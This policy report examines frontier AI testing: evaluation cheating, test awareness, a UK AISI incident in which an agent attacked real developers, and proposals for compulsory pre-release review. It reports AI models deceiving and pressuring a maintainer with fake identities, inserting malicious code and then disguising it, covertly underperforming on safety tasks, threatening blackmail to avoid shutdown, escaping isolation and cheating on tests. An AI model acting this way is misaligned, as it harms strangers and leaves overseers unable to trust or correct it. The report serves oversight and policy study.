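A model cheats when it gets a correct answer in a way the test designers didn't intend, for example by finding the answer online. On 21 July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

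A run in which the model cheated is hard to score. Counting it as a success overstates the model's ability to do the intended task, but counting it as a failure may understate that ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't existed. Leaving the run out can also distort the result, since models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest.

METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the scoring of cheating matters. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its estimate for Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring rule. The lowest figure is about a day and a half of work and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. If a government wanted to know whether Sol could do a week of an expert hacker's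 work, the answer would depend on which rule was used.

In a hacking test, cheating can be evidence of ability, because a model that finds a flaw in the test has shown some of the skill the testers were looking for. A report should therefore count runs with cheating separately and describe what the model did. Someone has to read the transcripts to find these runs. UK AISI has released an open-source tool, Transect, that helps staff follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the record.

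### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or hold back its abilities. Disguising a test is difficult. In April 2026, UK AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

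Models' ability to recognise tests has already limited what testers can conclude. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, UK AISI staff Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran parts of the July incident in simulation with several models. They left GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it recognised the simulation too often. Claude Opus 5.5 never carried out the attack, although earlier Anthropic models often did. The researchers think this improvement may partly reflect the model's awareness that someone might be checking its alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as intended.

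Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Improved training would give customers a safer model, but an improvement that depends on recognising the evaluation could disappear in ordinary use. UK AISI is working on more realistic simulations, which would help settle the question.

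Bad behaviour in a simulation is also hard to interpret, since a model may attack because it correctly believes nobody will get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that testers should still treat it as important evidence, because some models claim to be in a simulation even in real use. They also point to the July incident, a test in which Mythos 5 wrongly described real people as simulated. A model's recognition that it is being tested therefore weakens a reassuring result more than a worrying one.

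There is also evidence that a model can quietly do worse on certain kinds of work. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes an OpenAI experiment on otherwise matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking list when the task was presented as safety research, and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research. One researcher, Marcus Williams, saw no evidence of a strategy and suggested that the model might find the safety tasks dubious but avoid refusing openly. If a model did the same in a test of weapons knowledge, its score would be too low whatever the reason, though OpenAI's experiment doesn't show that this happens.

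Some tests of behaviour have more basic faults. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, UK AISI found in July 2025 that many studies of "scheming", in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it, relied on anecdotes and lacked clear hypotheses and control conditions. In one well-known experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off the model's other options. Such demonstrations can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how common it is. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, defended them as a way to teach people what the risks look like.

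### Small samples

Ten runs give only a rough idea of how often a model succeeds. On "The Last Ones", UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, the first version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and the newer version in 6 of 10, as ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* also reported.

The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true success rate. If a model succeeds in a share p of n runs, the 95% interval is:

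[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

| Successes | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 15 of 50 | 30% | 19% to 44% |
| 30 of 50 | 60% | 46% to 72% |

With ten runs each, the intervals overlap too much to firmly separate the two versions. If two equally good models succeeded nine times in 20 runs between them, chance alone would produce a split of 6 to 3 or wider about 37% of the time. With 50 runs each, the same success rates would give intervals that don't overlap.

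Running a test 50 times at 100 million tokens per run could use 5 billion tokens per model, so testers with a fixed budget must choose between longer runs and more runs. UK AISI's open-source tool optstop helps by continuing tests where the results are still uncertain and stopping them where the results are precise enough.

### Changes after the test

A test result applies to the version of the model the testers tested, with the safeguards and tools it had at the time. The second version of Mythos Preview, for instance, was probably better at hacking than the first, though both had the same name.

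People outside the company can also change a model if they can download it. In October 2026, UK AISI published a study of whether filtering training data works as a safeguard for open-weight protein models, which are used in biology. The filtering was effective, but further training by someone else might undo its effect.

New attacks can also make a test result out of date. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method of producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Safeguards that had held up in January might then have needed a new test. The institute had called repeat evaluations essential as early as 2024, but each one takes up staff who could be testing a new model.

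### UK AISI's incident of July 2026

From 25 to 28 July 2026, UK AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. To measure the models' full capabilities, staff gave the agents live internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. Mythos 5 acted outside its task in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five, compared with one of Sol's 35. These rates are poor guides to how either model would behave elsewhere. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

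In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that it had mistaken two developers with no connection to the test for legitimate targets, partly because of coincidental keyword matches. Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a project maintainer into approving the code. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files meant to get people, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

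The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public was suspicious of it and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that several attempts had nearly succeeded and failed only because people were vigilant.

General security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July. Within about an hour, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. The institute notified GitHub, the website that hosts the project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and alert the users the agents had contacted. The institute also contacted others affected and published its account on 4 August.

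UK AISI gave several reasons for the behaviour. The task was hard, and errors in some prompts made it appear impossible to solve within the permitted scope. In other runs, the agent misbehaved even though its instructions were correct. Testers had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because they assumed the models' training made this unnecessary. The institute also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved.

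Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* called the institute's report admirably thorough, but asked why the test went ahead with so little monitoring four days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. The criticism is fair, because OpenAI's disclosure was a clear warning that agents in a cyber test might attack outsiders.

### What the October investigation found

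Järviniemi and colleagues at the institute wanted to know whether Mythos 5 had attacked real people because it really believed they were part of the test. They used the record of the attack to summarize the model's work up to the point where it was about to submit the malicious code. They then added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, making up to 16 changes to the summary. In a simulation, they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

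After about four changes, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 changes. They then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The 95% Wilson confidence interval for that rate is about 4% to 30%.

Six of the seven models in the experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The size of the gap between their answers and their behavior depended partly on how the researchers worded the question. Even so, the finding is a reason not to rely on quick tests that only ask a model what it would do or whether something is wrong. Mythos 5 could have passed such a test and still attacked the maintainer.

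The model also gave bad reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It often treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding assistants as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human developers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" because the errors always favoured continuing the attack.

Some of Mythos 5's answers included the claim that exercise designers had planted the maintainer's project as a route to the solution. Designers often plant a route in a cyber range, so a model may learn to look for one. UK AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has no planted attack path, according to Help Net Security. This makes the range more like a real network, and might also make models less likely to look for clues left by a designer.

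In its own analysis, Anthropic restarted the task from one point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The faults in the test can't fully explain what happened, since other models in a similar position mostly didn't attack.

Neither UK AISI nor Anthropic has established exactly what in the model's training led to the attack. UK AISI said it would need more information about the training and further experiments, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The study covered only cybersecurity tests, so it is also unclear whether models reason this way about other work.

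### What UK AISI changed

After the incident, UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It also searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour, iTnews reported. By 1 October, it was ready to resume most of its testing. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a review of how staff design tests and their environments. The National Cyber Security Centre supported the work.

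These changes make a test safer but can make it less realistic. For instance, GPT-6 Astra sometimes detected mistakes in UK AISI's simulated internet. The loss of realism seems acceptable because testers can repeat an experiment with uncertain results, but may not be able to undo an attack on a stranger.

Developers have also restricted their models' access to the live web. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models with a stored copy of the web, and Anthropic has disabled live access in its internal evaluations, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. OpenAI said it couldn't yet isolate the models completely because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections.

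### Accidents in company and contractor tests

UK AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose. In other cases, the people who ordered the test thought the agents were offline. Anthropic found four incidents in which a configuration error had connected Claude models to the open internet, all in tests built by one evaluation partner.

Anthropic found the first three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 runs. Two of the affected organisations it reached hadn't noticed the activity until Anthropic told them, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. OpenAI had a similar accident in a test by Irregular. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that one of OpenAI's models hacked a real website that had the same name as the exercise's invented company.

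Irregular later traced the accidents its customers had disclosed to the same problem in one test scenario. One contractor's mistake had therefore caused accidents at two competing developers. A government that hires the same contractor could be exposed to the same mistake, even if its own staff do everything right.

In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that was meant to isolate them. Checking the configuration would have caught Irregular's error, but might not have stopped that attack.

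### Who should be responsible?

When a developer and a government run a test together, each controls some of the things that could go wrong. The developer supplies the model and knows how it has behaved before. The government institute or its contractor usually controls the machines that run the agent's commands.

The US guidance of October 2026 contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They include giving an agent only the access it needs for its task and testing the controls before relying on them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Much of this advice addresses the "operator", but in a shared test either party might assume the other is the operator, so their agreement should assign each responsibility to a named party.

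**Containment** should be the responsibility of whoever controls the machines, because they can check every connection before the first run. If a contractor controls them, the institute or developer that hired it should check them too. The developer should warn testers about earlier incidents and withhold any version with reduced safeguards until it is satisfied with the containment. Neither the developer nor the testers should rely on the model behaving well. AISI (2026) wrote after its investigation that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

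Precautions can vary with the type of access. Multiple-choice questions need little containment, while an agent with hacking tools and reduced safeguards needs a lot. The British defence and security think tank RUSI (2026) consulted 39 experts, including people from government and frontier developers, to produce a matrix of access types and their risks. An agreement could use a similar matrix to set minimum precautions for each kind of test.

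Either party should be able to **stop a test**, but both should have to agree to restart it. UK AISI has to do most of the monitoring because it doesn't want developers to record its test sessions, but it could run the developer's monitoring software on its own machines. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour immediately.

A developer could misuse its power to stop tests by halting one that was producing embarrassing results. To discourage this, the agreement could require the developer to give its safety reasons in writing and make up the lost time. Before a test restarts, the US guidance calls for checks that the monitoring and shutdown systems work, and for senior leaders to be satisfied with the level of risk.

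The party that holds the records of what the agent did should notify those affected, because it can identify them soonest. UK AISI did this after its own incident. The developer should then search its own records for similar cases. The US guidance also asks organisations to meet any legal duty to report to CISA, share details voluntarily with CAISSI and the NSA, and inform the public as early as feasible where appropriate.

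This reporting system has a weakness when the government runs the test. If CAISSI had an accident, for example, it would be one of the bodies receiving its own report. An outside investigator should therefore examine serious accidents in government tests. UK AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR for an independent review. METR has the necessary skills, but it depends on Anthropic for access to the company's models and offices, so a second reviewer without ties to UK AISI or Anthropic would make the findings more convincing.

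The agreement should also cover faults discovered months later. An SC Media opinion article argues that customers should have a right to find out whether a faulty configuration affected their past tests. That would require testers to record which version of the test environment they used, how it was configured and who approved it. The same record would help a government decide which of its published results to correct.

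## Should government testing before release be compulsory?

A developer and a testing institute can agree on who may stop a test and who reports an accident, but the developer can also refuse any agreement. A government that wants to remove that choice can require developers to hand over a model, wait for a review before releasing it, or get approval to release it. These options differ mainly in who has to prove what and what happens if the tester does not finish in time.

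| System | Who has to show what | If the tester is late |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | The tester must find a danger and persuade the developer to act | The developer can release the model |
| Duty to give access | The tester must find a danger, but the developer can't refuse the test | The developer can release the model |
| Duty to wait for a review | The government must find a danger before a deadline | The developer can release the model after the deadline |
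| Release only with approval | The developer must convince the government that the model is safe enough | The developer has to keep waiting |

If developers must wait for a government review that has no deadline, they effectively need approval to release a model, because the agency can block it by never finishing the review.

### Britain, the European Union and China

Pre-release testing is voluntary in Britain. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). He also pointed out that UK AISI already received early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic later kept Mythos 5.1 from British testers, which weakens that defence of the voluntary system. A British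 law would have to settle whether the duty covers only the model or also the agent built around it, including its tools, logins and network access. Testing the model alone could miss dangers that appear only when the model can act.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers of the models that pose the widest risks must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to examine it. If it finds a serious risk, it can make the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't have to wait for the Commission to test a model before they release it, so a slow investigation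 doesn't delay the release.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, deals more directly with testing before release. Signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff, and to give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on the market. They don't need independent evaluators if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and couldn't appoint anyone qualified. The exception for failed searches could matter a lot because so few organisations can do this work. The evaluators may also be private firms, so a model can go on sale in Europe without any government having tested it.

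China comes closest to requiring approval. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the company has to wait until the internet regulator accepts its filing. Much of the assessment concerns the content the service produces, including political content, so a pass is weak evidence about the risks of hacking or weapons. The rules don't apply to a model a company uses only for research or inside its own business.

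### Proposals in the US Congress

American testing is voluntary under Executive Order 14409. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer introduced with a Republican colleague, Mike Lawler, on 10 November 2026, would make NSA reviews compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before they deployed a substantially modified version. They would also have to explain how they had trained and tested the model and how they planned to deploy it.

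The NSA would have 30 days for each review and could extend it once by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The developer could then generally deploy the model only if it implemented the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway, MeriTalk reports. The bill would therefore give the NSA something close to a power of approval, but only if it found a problem in time. The Commerce Department would write the regulations with the NSA and others, giving Commerce a larger role than it has under the executive order.

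Rep. Josh Gottheimer supports compulsory testing because cooperation depends on who the developer is. In a statement from his office, he acknowledged that "good actors" had worked with the government after Anthropic announced Mythos, but argued that nobody could count on this always being the norm.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory tests in 2025. Their bill would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department for systems above a threshold of computing power, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The text introduced in the US Senate would ban developers from deploying an advanced system unless they had met their duties under the bill, with a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. Those duties are to cooperate, for example by handing over details of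 the model's training and architecture, so a developer that had cooperated fully could apparently release a model that did badly in the tests.

The government could also make passing a review a condition of its contracts. In May 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies should pass a security review to be eligible for federal contracts, as CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* reported. The rule would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. A company could still release a model that failed, but it would be ineligible for the contracts. Some companies might accept that. Anthropic relied heavily on federal contracts but still refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and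 the Defense Department designated it a supply-chain risk.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, focuses on stopping a dangerous model rather than testing it first. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow models the government considered too dangerous, and would require the companies to build the technical means to comply, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Unlike a review before release, this power could be used on a model that became dangerous after its release.

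### Compulsory audits by private firms

A law can require an outside check without giving the job to government. Illinois, California and New York have laws on frontier AI safety, but only Illinois requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Virginia has told state officials to study whether a system of independent verification organisations would work, but the study places no requirements on companies.

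Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, introduced a federal version in July 2026, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (US House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill would require frontier developers to disclose details of their models and plan in writing for severe risks, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. They would also have to report safety incidents and let independent verification organisations examine their work. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said that both large developers and safety advocates supported outside auditing.

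Developers may find audits easier to accept because audits do not have to delay a release. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety plan without running the model. Government testers look for dangers in a particular model and can use secret knowledge to do so. A company could pass an audit of its procedures and still release a model with a serious flaw that nobody had looked for.

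The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a draft that would also bar states from regulating how companies develop models. That ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it. The office of Lori Trahan, Obernolte's Democratic co-author, said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The effect on safety would then depend largely on how strict the federal audits were, because a weak federal requirement could replace a stronger one in Illinois.

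The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also relies on outside auditors, but creates no legal duty to hire them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, promising internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord does not require government testing, and a company that broke its promise would face embarrassment but no penalty.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

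In June 2026, the US government intervened after a release, without any law on AI testing. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter applying export controls to both models. No foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use them without a licence, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back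 on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

The US government sent the letter in response to a report by researchers at Amazon, not because of the tests that governments ran before the release. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Its researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government, UK AISI, private groups and Anthropic's staff had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total and found no universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

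The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic tried the same task on eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

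An administration official told Axios that the model also had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems (*Scoop*, 2026). A better safeguard on Fable 5 wouldn't have met that condition. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the security concern, so the company couldn't tell from it what it had to prove to get the model back.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI then tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. This suggests that government testers may have been less worried about the original safeguards than the officials who imposed the controls were, though Anthropic, which reported the judgement, has an obvious interest in it.

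### Was the order legal?

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without public consultation. The letter cited both a regulation on military-intelligence users in specified countries, including Russia and China, and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

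Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that either one supports the order. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. Export rules also treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export only if the company "releases" the technology, and people who use Fable 5 get answers without seeing the model's weights or code. Commerce could reply that a foreign company might collect enough answers to train a copy of the model. But the rules exempt the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the original code from it, so the possibility of copying may not be enough to make access a release.

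Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework plausible on its face. He suggested that some of the model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. He too thought it far from clear that using a model remotely is an export, and noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

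Trump's executive order ruled out compulsory licensing ten days before the letter. Yet when the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. For those 19 days, the United States in practice required approval for one company's models, without published criteria or a deadline. The government reportedly did not plan to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

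This is a strong argument for a law, whatever one thinks of the jailbreak. A government that considers a model dangerous will look for a way to stop it, and without a legal procedure for doing so, it may use powers that Congress wrote for other purposes. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a procedure. Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer rules that bind its competitors equally, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

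After the suspension, Anthropic offered designated government partners earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, though it still decides which models qualify. Bove (2026) writes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company had recently filed to go public, and that open hostility from the government could have threatened those plans. Access that a company gives under such pressure is only partly voluntary.

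### What would a 30-day wait cost?

A 30-day review would have kept Fable 5 unavailable for longer than the suspension did. The review might still have caused less disruption, because customers wouldn't yet have built the model into their products. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for hidden links to Fable 5 in sales systems, programming tools and automated agents.

A month is a long time for a developer because the leading model is often overtaken quickly. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a capabilities index, and the top model has kept its lead for a median of about seven weeks. A 30-day review would take up roughly three-fifths of that time, and with the extension in Gottheimer's bill, it could last longer than the typical lead.

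This comparison overstates the loss if every competitor has to wait. If two developers finish their models seven weeks apart and both wait 30 days, they still release them seven weeks apart. A developer falls behind if its review takes longer than a competitor's, or if the law doesn't cover the competitor. Moonshot, for example, could publish another open-weight model from Beijing while an American company waited for the NSA. A common rule could even reduce the pressure to rush, since no covered company could gain by cutting the review short.

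Customers and the public also pay for delay, because they get useful tools later, including tools for finding and fixing security flaws. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a 30-day wait costs everyone $500 million in total, that there is a 1% chance that the model has a dangerous flaw, and that the review has a 50% chance of finding and fixing it. The wait is worthwhile if the flaw would otherwise do more than $100 billion of damage:

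$500 million ÷ (0.01 × 0.5) = $100 billion

If the review has only a 10% chance of catching the flaw, the figure rises to $500 billion. The case for compulsory testing therefore depends heavily on how good the tests are. It also depends on who bears the costs, because a developer bears much of the cost of waiting, while strangers would suffer most of the damage from an attack. A developer that considers only its own interests will therefore choose a shorter review than the public would want.

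### Capacity and deadlines

Thirty days would be much better than the three working days that UK AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6, but only if the tester had enough staff to use them. If developers submitted 20 models a year, a tester would have an average of 1.6 under review at any time (20 × 30 ÷ 365), or 3.3 if every review used the extension. At 10 to 100 people per model, the range from Stein and colleagues' survey, the tester would need about 16 to 160 people for the 30-day reviews, and more to review any modified versions.

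Gottheimer's rule for late reviews gives the NSA a reason to hurry, but it could also reward a developer for answering questions slowly or submitting several modified versions at once. To prevent this, a law could start the review period only when testers have full access, and pause it whenever the developer's answers are overdue.

Approval has the opposite weakness, because it gives officials a reason to be too cautious, especially if they have too few staff to be confident in their results. They can expect public blame if they approve a model that later causes a disaster, but few people will notice if a useful model arrives three months late.

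### Secrecy, capture and false assurance

A compulsory review by the NSA would probably be hard for outsiders to examine. Secrecy matters more when an agency can stop a release, because a developer can't contest a finding it isn't allowed to read. A law could require the NSA to give the developer written reasons, let a judge review secret evidence, and publish a summary once the danger had passed.

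Industry could also gain too much influence over the rules. Sacks worried that licensing would lead to "regulatory capture", in which the biggest AI companies shape the rules to suit themselves and keep smaller competitors out. Companies already have some influence under voluntary testing. After the suspension, Anthropic offered government testers its own staff, software and "a significant compute allocation". It is also drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating jailbreaks by how much they help an attacker, how many tasks they work on, how easy they are to turn into an attack, and how easy they are to find.

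A scale like that would have been useful in June, when nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be before a government acts. But the companies would have an interest in setting the threshold high, so a public body should set it. That body needs a budget for its own staff and computers so that it doesn't depend on the companies it judges.

A president could also use the power of approval to punish a company that had displeased him. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls on Anthropic and linked them to the Pentagon's earlier break with the company. This doesn't prove that Commerce acted out of hostility, but it shows why a blocking power needs published criteria and a right of appeal.

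Approval can also make people trust a model too much. Less than four weeks after Lutnick announced the approval of Fable 5, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project during a British test. UK AISI had switched off the safeguards against hacking, so the incident doesn't show that Fable 5's safeguards were weak. The June dispute, however, was about whether a person could misuse the model, not whether it might attack someone without being asked. A customer who heard only the word "approve" might have assumed that the government had considered both risks.

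### Who should have to prove what?

Some opponents of today's testing arrangements object that the public wrongly has to prove that AI is dangerous. They argue that if leading scientists warn that a technology could cause human extinction, its makers should have to show that it won't before they continue. Under voluntary testing, companies continue until an outsider demonstrates a problem, and outsiders often have little time and depend on the companies for access. These opponents also argue that testing draws money and attention away from campaigns for binding laws.

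The objection is right about who bears the burden, because even the American AI Security Act would let a developer release a model if the NSA ran out of time. Requiring companies to give access would at least stop them from deciding who may look for the evidence.

A strict reversal of the burden of proof would be very hard to meet, though, because no current test can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Anthropic argued in June that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, nobody could release a new one, since every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. People who want to halt AI development might welcome that result, but they should then argue for a halt directly instead of presenting it as a testing rule.

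Testing may also make binding laws easier to pass. It is easier for legislators to require companies to submit to existing testers than to create the duty and the testers at the same time. The EU, California, New York and Illinois all passed laws while voluntary testing was growing, which is evidence against the claim that testing crowds out regulation, although stronger laws might have passed without the testing.

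A more workable rule would require the developer to explain, with evidence, why the risk is below a published limit. The government would check the explanation and try to disprove it. Gaps in the developer's evidence would count against the developer.

### How far should the law go now?

The evidence supports legally requiring developers to give government testers access more strongly than it supports a general requirement for approval before release. Developers have withheld a model from one government and refused another's request to pause a release, and testers who depend on goodwill can't do much about either. A duty of access would take developers little time and wouldn't require anyone to agree in advance on what counts as too dangerous.

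A short wait before release is also reasonable for models above a capability threshold, if the tester has enough staff. The threshold should cover biological and chemical weapons as well as hacking. During the wait, the government should be able to block a release if it identifies a specific serious danger and gives its reasons. Requiring government approval for every release would take agreed limits and better tests, which don't yet exist. A rule tied to public release wouldn't cover models that a company uses only internally, so the duty to give the tester access should apply to those models too.

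Congress may take up the question in 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and that more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Some members of both parties support compulsory safety rules for frontier developers, but Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, warn that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Bills that haven't become law when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.
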